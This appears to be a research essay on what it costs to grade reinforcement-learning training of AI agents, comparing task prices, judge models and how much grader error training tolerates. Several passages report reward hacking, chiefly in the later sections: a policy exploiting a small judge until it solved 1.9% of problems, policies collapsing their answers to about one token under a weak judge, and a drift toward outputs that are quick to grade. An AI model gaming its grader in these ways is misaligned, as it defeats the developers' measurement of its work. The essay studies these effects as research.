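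The available budget figures are closer to Greenblatt's ratio than to the rough parity in Mechanize's forecast. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different companies and OpenAI's covers much more than reinforcement learning.

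### What tasks cost and how reuse spreads the cost

Barber and Denain's interviews, published by Epoch AI around the start of 2026, give the most direct evidence on prices. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though an especially complex software task could, in rare cases, cost $20,000. The price of an environment depends on how faithfully it imitates the original. Barber and Denain cite a SemiAnalysis figure of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg puts the top of the market higher, at hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions for copies of business software.

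An environment can support many tasks. If developers write 200 tasks for a $20,000 website, the website costs $100 per task. The $300,000 replica would cost $1,500 per task. According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories buy these websites once and reuse them for later models, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

The following figures spread the price of a task over every grade it produces, at a group size of 64:

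| Price of the task | Cost per grade after one pass | Cost per grade after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| $20,000 | $312.50 | $62.50 |

Even after five passes, a $2,000 task has cost more per grade than the $1 judge in the earlier examples, but far less than a $100 expert. That makes it a bargain if its automatic grader checks for what the expert would have looked for.

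These figures also depend on whether the sale is exclusive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale of a task or environment costs the laboratory four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A laboratory that wants to keep its training material from competitors therefore gives up much of the saving from sharing the build cost with them.

### Mechanize's forecast a year later

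In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would probably pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models within about a year. About five months later, Barber and Denain recorded a usual range with an upper end of $2,000.

The unit prices published in late 2026 come mainly from China. In November, 硅星人 reported prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of workplace activity with the full sequence of operations. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) gave the same prices later that month. These records are less than finished tasks, since they may come without a grader. Pay is much lower at the bottom of the market, where platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours, according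 to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

Total spending is large, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right. *本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026) reports Handshake's estimate that several leading AI companies each spend close to $1 billion a year on human data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments. As Greenblatt pointed out, $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000.

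The predicted price is therefore unconfirmed, and the published figures for ordinary tasks are below it. Erdil and colleagues were closer in predicting how the market would change. They expected laboratories to rely more on full-time experts and less on cheap contractors, and Z Finance reports that Handshake AI now employs about 800 experts full-time. Z Finance also describes buyers in China who test whether each supplier's data improves their models and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. Human labour is still the main cost at Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, which pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

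DeepSeek's practice counts against another prediction by Erdil and colleagues, that laboratories would move away from tasks that software generates in bulk. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. They think leading laboratories probably combine this method with another, in which a program inserts bugs into working code. Both methods work because the code already has tests, so someone else has done much of the work of building a grader. Merger models and legal memos rarely come with anything equivalent.

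### Where the three views part

The disagreement between these two views and the grading-cost view comes down to five factual questions:

| Question | Grading-cost view | Cheap-grader view | Build-cost view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the bill for running graders? | Large compared with rollouts, for skills that no program can check | Small already, or soon to be | Small compared with the cost of tasks and computing |
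| What do cheap grades teach? | Less than accurate grades, or the wrong thing | Nearly as much as accurate grades | It depends on the task and rubric more than on the judge's price |
| Do policies exploit cheap graders? | Yes, because a cheap grader is usually a proxy | Too seldom to outweigh the savings | Yes, wherever the builder left a loophole |
| Can developers ration expensive grades? | Only by giving up some learning | Yes, but they will seldom need to | Yes, but it saves little |
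| Do skills that are costly to grade lag? | Yes, for as long as accurate grades stay expensive | Only until a cheap model can judge them | Only if good tasks for them are also costly to build |

The last question does most to separate the views. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei expects his law to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence". The build-cost view also implies uneven progress, but in different skills. Training an agent to operate a complex business application is expensive because someone has to build a replica of the application, though a program can then check the result for almost nothing. A prompt for a strategy memo costs little to write, but an expert may need an hour to judge the memo well. Agents should improve more slowly at writing memos if running costs decide which skills get trained, and at operating business applications if build costs do. If cheap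 graders suffice, agents should get better at writing memos as soon as an inexpensive model can apply a rubric to them.

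## How large the grading bill is compared with the cost of the attempts

The grading-cost view is right only if grading is expensive relative to rollouts, at least for skills that no program can check. Few studies publish both costs. The most detailed figures come from Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks, which have a median of 104 criteria each. The team recorded the cost of each attempt and the cost of grading it with several judges, but did not train an agent on these tasks.

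### Banking tasks with long rubrics

Dücker and colleagues generated 24 rollouts, one per task, half with Gemini 2.5 Pro and half with GLM-5. The rollouts cost $14.36 in model fees, an average of about $0.60 each. They then ran each judge over all 24, so a judge's average cost per rollout is its total cost divided by 24.

The table includes Gandalf, the team's own reactive judge, and RewardKit, a similar judge that another team developed at about the same time. Archipelago is the judge that sends the changed files as text to a model once for every criterion, and Agent-as-a-Judge is the workflow judge. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of real faults a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.504.

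| Judge and model | Cost per grade | Grading share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardKit, GPT-5.4-Nano | $0.18 | 23% | 0.849 |
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | $0.41 | 41% | 0.864 |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4-Mini | $0.58 | 49% | 0.883 |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | $1.95 | 76% | 0.852 |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | $2.06 | 77% | 0.892 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | $2.22 | 79% | 0.702 |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.4 | $6.03 | 91% | 0.765 |

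A group of 64 rollouts would cost about $38. Grading them would add $26 with Gandalf and Gemini 3 Flash, or $386 with Archipelago and GPT-5.4. The more expensive judge is also less accurate. Dücker and colleagues work for Handshake AI and designed Gandalf, so they had an interest in Gandalf doing well. They also gave it written guidance on banking conventions that Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge did not receive, but in a separate test, removing that guidance made no clear difference to Gandalf's F1 score. RewardKit, a rival product, matched Gandalf's accuracy with three of the four models on which the team compared them, and cost 24% to 44% less with all four.

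The grading share also depends on which model makes the attempts. Rollouts cost an average of $0.96 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.24 with GLM-5. If a grade from Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.41 in both cases, grading makes up 30% of the combined cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GLM-5. A developer who runs the policy on its own hardware may pay less than these retail prices for rollouts, which would raise the grading share further if it still buys grades from another company. These figures exclude the cost of running the software environment, converting documents to text and retrying failed grades.

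### Why one rubric can cost eight times as much to apply

The AutoRubric judge resends the whole trajectory for every criterion, and this repeated reading accounts for much of its cost. With Gemini 3 Flash, it cost $3.37 per rollout, eight times as much as Gandalf with the same model. It also disagreed with the bankers more often, on 11.1% of criteria compared with 9.2% for Gandalf.

The team stopped a run that used AutoRubric with GPT-5.4 because grading one task cost $189. At about 357,000 tokens a request, a rubric of median length would take about 37 million tokens, slightly more than the 35.6 million the agents read while producing all 24 rollouts. The agents' input was also cheap, because 78.6% of it received the discount for recently processed text.

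AutoRubric, which rereads the trajectory for each criterion, is much cheaper than Gandalf, which sends an agent to investigate, when rubrics are short. On OpenClaw, a set of personal tasks such as managing a calendar and sending messages, each rubric had about 16 criteria. AutoRubric cost $0.06 per rollout there and Gandalf cost $0.32, both with Gemini 3 Flash. Gandalf was only slightly more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.955 against 0.934. AutoRubric was not cheaper when it had to reread a trajectory 104 times.

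Gandalf avoids most of the repetition by grading many criteria in one session. Having opened a spreadsheet to check the discount rate, it can use what it has read to check the tax rate as well. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria per session, which they call the batch size:

| Criteria per session | Cost per pass over 24 tasks | Cost per rollout | Grading share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
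| 64 | $9.87 | $0.41 | 41% | 0.858 |
| 16 | $25.72 | $1.07 | 64% | 0.880 |
| 4 | $71.85 | $2.99 | 83% | 0.870 |

Grading a rubric takes two judge sessions at a batch size of 64, about seven at 16 and about 26 at 4. Each extra session therefore added roughly 10 to 14 cents per rollout, mostly because a new judge had to explore the same files again. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 16 raised the F1 score by 0.022 and multiplied the cost by 2.6. Batches smaller than 16 cost even more and did not improve accuracy.

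The number of requests a judge makes can affect grading cost more than the price of its model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $48.62 per pass, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at $45.17, because it made about 1.5 times as many calls, with more text and reasoning in each. Dücker and colleagues say RewardKit was cheaper than Gandalf with GPT-5.4-Mini mainly because it made 31 requests per task, compared with Gandalf's 43.

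Grading with a long rubric doesn't have to cost more than the attempts. A developer who paid for AutoRubric on these tasks might conclude that the skill was too expensive to grade, although another judge could grade it more accurately for an eighth of the price.

### What judges cost in training runs

Three training studies report how much a judge added to the cost, though all three involve shorter work than the banking tasks. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most ten rounds per attempt. A program checked the final answer for an exact match, which cost almost nothing. The expense came from a model judge that assessed whether each round's search had found something new and relevant and whether the agent's reasoning was sound.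 In successful attempts, the trainer gave credit only to rounds that met both conditions, instead of crediting every round equally.

The judge, GPT-oss-120B, ran on its own GPU. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four without it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. Half of the extra 23.3 GPU-hours came from the judge's GPU, and the other half from running the four training GPUs for 2.9 hours longer. Judging thus accounted for about 40% of the run's GPU-hours, or about 20% if only the judge's own GPU is counted.

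The judge improved the larger model's score on a set of hard questions from 29.88 to 31.38. The runs with and without the judge both had 200 training steps, so it is unclear whether 66% more training without the judge would have achieved the same.

Judging took a much larger share in *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), a fact-checking study that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break a claim into questions, answer them from a document and decide whether the claim was true. Each attempt was short but needed many grades. A 32-billion-parameter judge assessed whether each question was answerable and covered a single point, whether the answer agreed with the document, and whether leaving the answer out would change the verdict.

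With this judge, training took 120 hours on two GPUs, one for the policy and one for the judge. The team then replaced the judge with eight small classifiers totalling about 3.2 billion parameters. Training and judging together fitted on one GPU and took 48 hours, so the total fell from 240 GPU-hours to 48. The policy and its training schedule were unchanged, so the large judge accounted for at least 80% of the original GPU-hours, including at least 72 hours of delay on the policy's GPU.

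Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on nine tests similar to the training data, and by 1.5 and 0.6 points on two less similar ones. Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, and would need to be done only once. But the classifiers learned from verdicts that the large judge had already given, whose cost Roy Dipta and colleagues do not include. A developer starting on a new skill would have to pay for some of the large judge's verdicts before it could train classifiers to replace it.

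*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write long articles and stories, and grading was a small part of the cost. The judge, a commercial model called Qwen-Plus, compared each new text with a reference text and picked the better one or declared a tie. A whole run cost $53.50 in judging fees and took 24 hours on eight GPUs. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the hardware would cost $576, so grading would be about 8% of the total. The run had about 400 steps with 32 texts each, so each grade cost less than half a cent.

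Although writing has no answer key, grading was cheap here compared with the attempts because the model could write up to 10,000 tokens and the judge made one overall comparison instead of a hundred separate checks. Judges tend to favour the first text they read, and the usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the grading cost. Lei and colleagues avoided this extra cost by always placing the model's text second, accepting that the bias would put the model at a disadvantage.

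They also chose a cheap judge, Qwen-Plus. It agreed with human annotators on 75% of comparisons, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude cost 7.5 times as much per input token and 12.5 times as much per output token. If Claude had used the same number of tokens, judging would have cost between $400 and $670 and made up 41% to 54% of the total. Preparing the training data, including the reference texts, cost about $600 in model fees, which would pay for judging 11 runs with Qwen-Plus.

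### Grades that take hours of computing

Some grades take a lot of computation even though a program produces them. In machine-learning engineering, an agent writes a program that trains a model, and the natural reward is how well that model predicts data it has not seen. Comparing the predictions with the right answers takes almost no time, but the agent's program has to run first. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) ran this program as part of the reward calculation, and they note that training a model for a hard problem can take days.

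Suppose a developer samples 128 programs and grades each one by running it, which means training a model for an hour on a GPU rented at $3 an hour. Grading would cost $384. The policy in this study had only three billion parameters and could probably write all 128 programs for less than a dollar, so grading would make up over 99% of the total. If an agent runs its own experiments before submitting, most of the computing counts as part of the rollout, so grading's share falls even though the total bill is no smaller.

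Slow grades also influenced what the policy learned. Yang and colleagues describe training systems in which many copies of the policy work at once and each result goes to the trainer as soon as it is ready. If the policy chooses program x with probability π(x), and x takes time Δt to run, then the number of results from x in a period T is about

π(x) × T / Δt

A program that runs in one minute returns 60 results in the time an equally likely one-hour program returns one, so it has 60 times as much influence on the policy. Slow programs may also hit a time limit and return no useful score. In one text-classification task, the policy settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

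Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each result's effect on the policy by Δt, which cancels the Δt in the formula. The developer still pays for the hours of computing, and the correction can't help a program that never finishes. The policy had moved towards solutions that were quick to grade, without anyone deciding that it should. The grading-cost view predicts this kind of selection between skills, but here it happened within a single skill.

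### The cost of grading PaperBench

PaperBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, involves all three kinds of grading expense. An agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. The grader first runs the submitted code, then checks the work against a rubric. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 criteria in total, or about 416 per paper.

Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at PaperBench by OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 in model fees. Grading a submission cost about $66 with the smaller o3-mini and about $830 with o1. The two models graded almost equally accurately, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.84. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a submission. Twenty hours of grading at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

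Grading makes up 14% of the combined cost of the attempt and its grading with o3-mini as the grader, 67% with o1 and 83% with the expert, excluding the cost of running the code. These figures use model prices from early 2025. Attempts and automated grades of that quality cost less today, but cheaper models do not make the expert's time cheaper. If the price of the attempt fell to $40, the expert's share would rise to 98%.

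PaperBench also shows that grading can be a modest share of the cost of a difficult, day-long task. The rubric had four times as many criteria as the banking tasks, and the o3-mini judge cost about 16 cents per criterion, against less than half a cent for Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash. Grading still cost less than the attempt because the attempt was so expensive. This low share depends on having a rubric, though, and writing one is part of the build cost.

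### Whether the share rises or falls as tasks get longer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect rollouts to become the main expense. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text and every token gives it something to learn from, whereas in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing.

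The true figure is often below one bit, because a result that was almost certain in advance conveys little. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail grade is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade provides one bit of information on average when the success rate is 50%, but only 0.14 bits when it is 2%. Longer tasks are easier to fail, so their rollouts tend to cost more and provide less information.

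As tasks get longer, grading makes up a smaller share of the total cost if the grader is a unit test with a fixed price or a judge that reads the finished trajectory once. In both cases, Ord's argument supports the view that developers should worry about the cost of attempts.

But the same argument gives developers a reason to spend more on each grade. If a rollout costs $100 and yields at most one bit, a wrong grade wastes an expensive attempt. With a judge that errs at random 10% of the time, developers need about 1.56 times as many rollouts for an equally clear signal, according to the earlier formula 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is now the error rate. If that judge is almost free, a perfect one is worth buying for up to about 56% of the cost of a rollout, which is $0.34 for a $0.60 rollout and $56 for a $100 one. At that limit, grading makes up 36% of total spending, however long the task is.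 If the almost free judge errs 20% of the time, the limit rises to 178% of the cost of a rollout and grading's share to 64%. Developers who can buy more accurate grades may therefore let spending on grades rise along with spending on rollouts.

Developers can also pay for more detailed grades. If a rubric can produce 100 different scores, one score could carry up to 6.6 bits, though the real figure is lower because some scores are much more common than others and judges make mistakes. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash raises the cost of a banking rollout from $0.60 to $1.01, which would be worth the extra money if it at least doubled what the policy learned from the attempt. Bits are only a rough guide to value, though, since a detailed score may mostly describe formatting.

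More detailed grading can be inexpensive when the extra information comes from a run that the developer has to pay for anyway. Yang and colleagues had a second copy of their small model insert print statements into each program before it ran, so that the output would show which stages the program had completed, such as loading the data or building a model. Each completed stage earned 0.1 points, so a program that crashed while saving its results now scored higher than one that crashed at the start.

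How the share changes with length thus depends on what the judge has to read:

- **A judge that checks each criterion separately against the whole trajectory** reads 2k/T times as much as the agent, where k is the number of criteria and T the number of steps. Its share falls if longer tasks have the same number of criteria and stays level if criteria grow in proportion to steps.
- **A judge that grades every step and reads the history before it**, as in Wang and colleagues' study, reads roughly as much as the agent does. Its share stays level.
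- **An expert** takes longer over bigger pieces of work. The expert's share can rise with length if the work to inspect grows faster than the cost of the attempt, and it rises over time as models get cheaper.

### Which tasks have grading as the main expense

Grading is clearly the main expense for work that only an expert can judge, and for work whose quality can be seen only after a long computation or experiment that the agent did not run itself. A better-designed judge does little to reduce either cost, so these tasks best fit the view that grading cost constrains reinforcement learning.

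For professional work with a detailed rubric, grading's measured share of the combined cost of attempts and grading ranges from 23% to 91%, depending mostly on the choice of judge. If grading were free, a developer using Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash could run 1.7 times as many banking rollouts on the same budget, while one using Archipelago with GPT-5.4 could run 11 times as many. Grading cost is a plausible reason to neglect a skill with the Archipelago setup, but a weak one with Gandalf.

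Building a task also seems to cost more than running and grading it if the developer uses an efficient judge. Over five passes with 64 rollouts each, grading a banking task using Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $131, and the rollouts would cost about $191. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly paid $200 to $2,000 per task, and a task with a hundred expert-written criteria is unlikely to be at the bottom of that range. Grading with Archipelago and GPT-5.4 would cost about $1,930, which is near the top of the range.

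Grading can take a larger share of the total cost for short attempts than for long ones. In the fact-checking study, where each attempt was a few questions and answers, judging took at least 80% of the computing. It took 14% of the cost of a 12-hour PaperBench attempt when o3-mini was the judge. Whether grading is the main expense therefore depends less on the length of an attempt than on the number of separate judgements and how much the grader must read or run for each one.

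## Whether a cheaper grader trains a worse agent

A cheap grader saves money only if the policy learns nearly as much from its grades as from accurate ones. Making up for the grader's mistakes takes extra rollouts, which cost almost nothing when answers are short but can cost more than accurate grading when tasks are long.

### An illustration of the trade-off

The following calculation is an illustration with invented error rates, not an experimental result. It uses the earlier formula for a grader that is wrong at random with probability e: if about half the rollouts succeed, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many of them. Here 1 − 2e is the gap between a successful rollout's chance of passing, 1 − e, and a failed one's, e. The cost of a fixed amount of signal is therefore proportional to

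(rollout cost + running cost of a grade) / (1 − 2e)²

The table compares a one-cent grader that is wrong 25% of the time with a one-dollar grader that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Cost of a rollout | Cost per unit of signal, one-cent grader | Cost per unit of signal, one-dollar grader |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.08 | $1.58 |
| $0.62 | $2.52 | $2.53 |
| $7.50 | $30.04 | $13.28 |

For a one-cent rollout, using the cheap grader costs about a twentieth as much per unit of signal as using the expensive one. For a $7.50 rollout, Mechanize's estimate for a demanding software task, the expensive grader cuts the cost per unit of signal by more than half, even though each of its grades costs a hundred times as much. The two graders break even when a rollout costs about $0.62, close to the $0.60 average that Dücker and colleagues paid on their banking tasks.

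Agents also fail long tasks more often, which strengthens the case for the expensive grader. Suppose only 2% of rollouts succeed. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the grader with a 10% error rate passes 18 of the 20 real successes and 98 of the 980 failures, so most of the rollouts it rewards are false successes. These add so much variation that the number of rollouts needed, relative to a perfect grader, rises from 1.6 times to about eight times. For the grader with a 25% error rate, it rises from four times to 39 times. The break-even rollout cost falls to about 25 cents.

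All of this assumes that the errors are random, independent of one another and unrelated to anything the policy does.

### How much random error training tolerates

Real graders may accept bad work more often than they reject good work, or the reverse. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives the gap between how often a grader accepts good work and how often it accepts bad work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a competition between ways of reasoning, and predicts that errors mainly slow learning as long as this gap is positive. At zero, the policy has nothing to learn from, and below zero, it gets worse.

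Researchers test such predictions by corrupting correct grades. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. With correct grades, the model scored 0.890 out of 1 late in training. When the team reversed every grade in 20% of the groups, the score changed by less than 0.01. It fell by about 0.02 when they reversed 30% of the groups, and substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. With 20% of the groups reversed, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

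Reversing the grades of individual rollouts did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. With correct grades, the best score was 0.900. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when whole groups were wrong together, 0.864 when the errors fell on individual rollouts and 0.854 when they fell on individual test results. This is probably because each rollout's advantage is calculated relative to the rest of its group. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed and the grader marks them all as failures, every advantage is still zero and the policy learns nothing false. If the grader errs on each rollout separately 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it marks at least one of the eight as a failure. When it marks exactly one, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and the policy learns to avoid it.

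Real errors seem to lie between these two patterns. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) used programs to grade 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. Eight grades with that correlation are worth about 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered most when the answers were expressions such as fractions, square roots or symbolic formulas, which a program may fail to match with the answer key. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem was. Because errors are correlated, a bigger group does less to average out a grader's mistakes than it would if they were independent, though a mistake that affects the whole group equally does the policy little harm.

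Tolerance of grading errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 40% of mathematics questions and a Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test. With correct grades, it reached 75.9%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed grades, although the gap was still 0.4. When El Mansouri and colleagues fixed the amount of training in advance, they found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Slower learning means a worse policy if the developer can't afford to train for longer.

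Studies disagree about whether false successes or false failures do more damage. In the programming experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, policies scored 14.6 when the grader's errors were mostly false successes, 16.0 when they were mostly false failures, and 20.8 when the grades were correct. The gap was 0.3 in both noisy cases. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which false failures did more damage. The difference may come from how often the policies succeeded. A grader has more chances to accept a failure when most rollouts fail, as they seem to have in the programming experiments, and more chances to reject a success when most succeed, as they often do on grade-school mathematics. If this explanation is right, developers training agents on hard, long tasks should prefer a strict grader to a lenient one.

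Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy. Qwen's results in mathematics can be misleading. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have had another source. Memorisation may be one, because the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the test problems after seeing the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance for bad grades in mathematics may therefore come from what it already knew.

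### Cheap judges for medical, legal and financial answers

Real judges do not make errors at random, so the most useful experiments train policies with real judges and compare the results. Plesner and colleagues did this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using more than 11,000 hours of Nvidia H100 GPU time. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, and PRBench, a similar set for law and finance. They trained only the largest policy on PRBench. Three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the finished policies.

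The table shows some of the scores on difficult medical questions, averaged over the three reference judges. Agreement is an F1 score that compares the training judge's verdicts with those of the reference judges. A dash means no run was completed.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
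| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

To compare judges across subjects, Plesner and colleagues divided each policy's improvement by the improvement that the best training judge produced. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave the 8B policy 95% of the best judge's improvement on average. At the prices given earlier, grading a full run of about 96,000 answers would cost about $43 with Gemma and about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6, or nearly 300 times as much. Claude cost about 80 times as much as Gemma when it graded three criteria at a time with little reasoning, as the training judges did.

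Choosing an even cheaper judge could save little money and train a worse policy. The team also tried picking the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate against the reference judges, or the cheapest overall if none qualified. This usually meant GPT oss 20B, which cost $0.08 per thousand tasks compared with Gemma's $0.45, a saving of about $36 on a run of 96,000 answers. The rule captured 82% of the available gain on average, but only 46% on a mixture of easier and harder medical questions. Paying more than Gemma's price did not reliably help. Grok 4.20 cost about ten times as much as Gemma in the screening test, and the policy it trained scored two points lower on the difficult medical questions and one point higher on the mixture.

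Training with some judges made policies worse. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one, and its score fell below where it had started. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge left all three policies worse than before. The 8B policy had started as a copy of this judge, but the 4B and 1.7B policies also got worse, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges as closely as Gemma 4 26B did, so a developer who compared only the two judges' F1 scores would have had no reason to choose Gemma.

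The results don't show that a cheap judge trains a policy as well as an expensive one. The team never trained a policy with any of the three reference judges, because grading would have cost too much. Gemma's 95% is relative to the best gain from the judges they did use, and training with Claude might have produced a larger gain. They also picked Gemma after seeing how its policies performed, and did no controlled repeat runs to measure the effect of chance.

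The tasks were also very different from long agent work. Each was a single written answer of at most 5,000 tokens, which is cheap to produce, and in the illustration above a cheap grader is the better choice when rollouts are cheap. In law and finance, the answers grew towards the token limit during training, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them, depending on the run. The scores in those two domains therefore partly reflect how each policy handled the limit.

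### How weak a judge can be

Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the reference judges on about a fifth of criteria, an error rate that would be damaging in the illustration. A rubric reduces the damage because errors on separate criteria partly cancel when the judge adds up the scores. Suppose one answer meets eight of 12 equally weighted criteria and another meets four. A judge that gets each criterion wrong 20% of the time, independently, will rank the two answers correctly about 84% of the time and reverse them about 7% of the time.

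This may explain why safe levels of accuracy differ so much between studies. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Gemma was 79% accurate on difficult medical questions, which is within the range that did harm in those experiments, yet training with it produced one of the best policies. A developer can't apply an accuracy threshold from one kind of grading to another.

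A more accurate grader can also improve the trained policy less than expected. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics judge, xVerify, that was much more accurate than the program it replaced but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

A weak enough judge, though, trains a much worse policy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also trained a policy on their Python problems with judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass the tests. The policy scored 0.487 before training. Its best score after training was 0.900 when the tests were run, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge therefore produced about 93% of the gain from running the tests, and the smaller one about 53%, although each figure comes from a single run.

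Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the outcome depends on the training method as well as the judge. They trained models on grade-school mathematics and replaced the program that usually checks answers against a key with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. A policy of the same size solved 37.5% of problems before training and 72.9% after training with the program, but only 1.9% after training with the judge, because it learned to exploit the judge.

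The team then added a penalty on large gradients, which steers the policy away from answers whose score would change sharply if the policy changed slightly. With the same judge, the policy reached 67.8% with this penalty, compared with 55.5% with the more familiar penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In a separate experiment, the gradient penalty increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. In a comparison of several judges, a weaker judge with the penalty matched a stronger one without it. A developer may therefore gain more by changing the training method than by paying for a better judge. But the tasks were short and had answer keys, so the answers were unusually easy to judge.

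### Judges and programmatic checks for computer-use agents

The SeekJudge study is the most direct test with agents. Wan and colleagues compared a 9-billion-parameter judge with the hand-written programmatic checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They used tasks in the Chrome browser, a slide editor and the operating system, with 12 to 24 training tasks in each group. For each group, they separately trained two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, changing only the source of the reward, and tested them on tasks not used in training.

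Policies trained with SeekJudge succeeded on more of the new tasks than policies trained with programmatic checks, by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the six combinations of policy and task group. The standard error was 1.15 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter policy succeeded on 28.0% of tasks when trained with SeekJudge and 22.9% when trained with programmatic checks. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the rates were 31.6% and 30.2%. On operating-system tasks, however, the larger policy did better with programmatic checks (26.7%) than with SeekJudge (24.2%).

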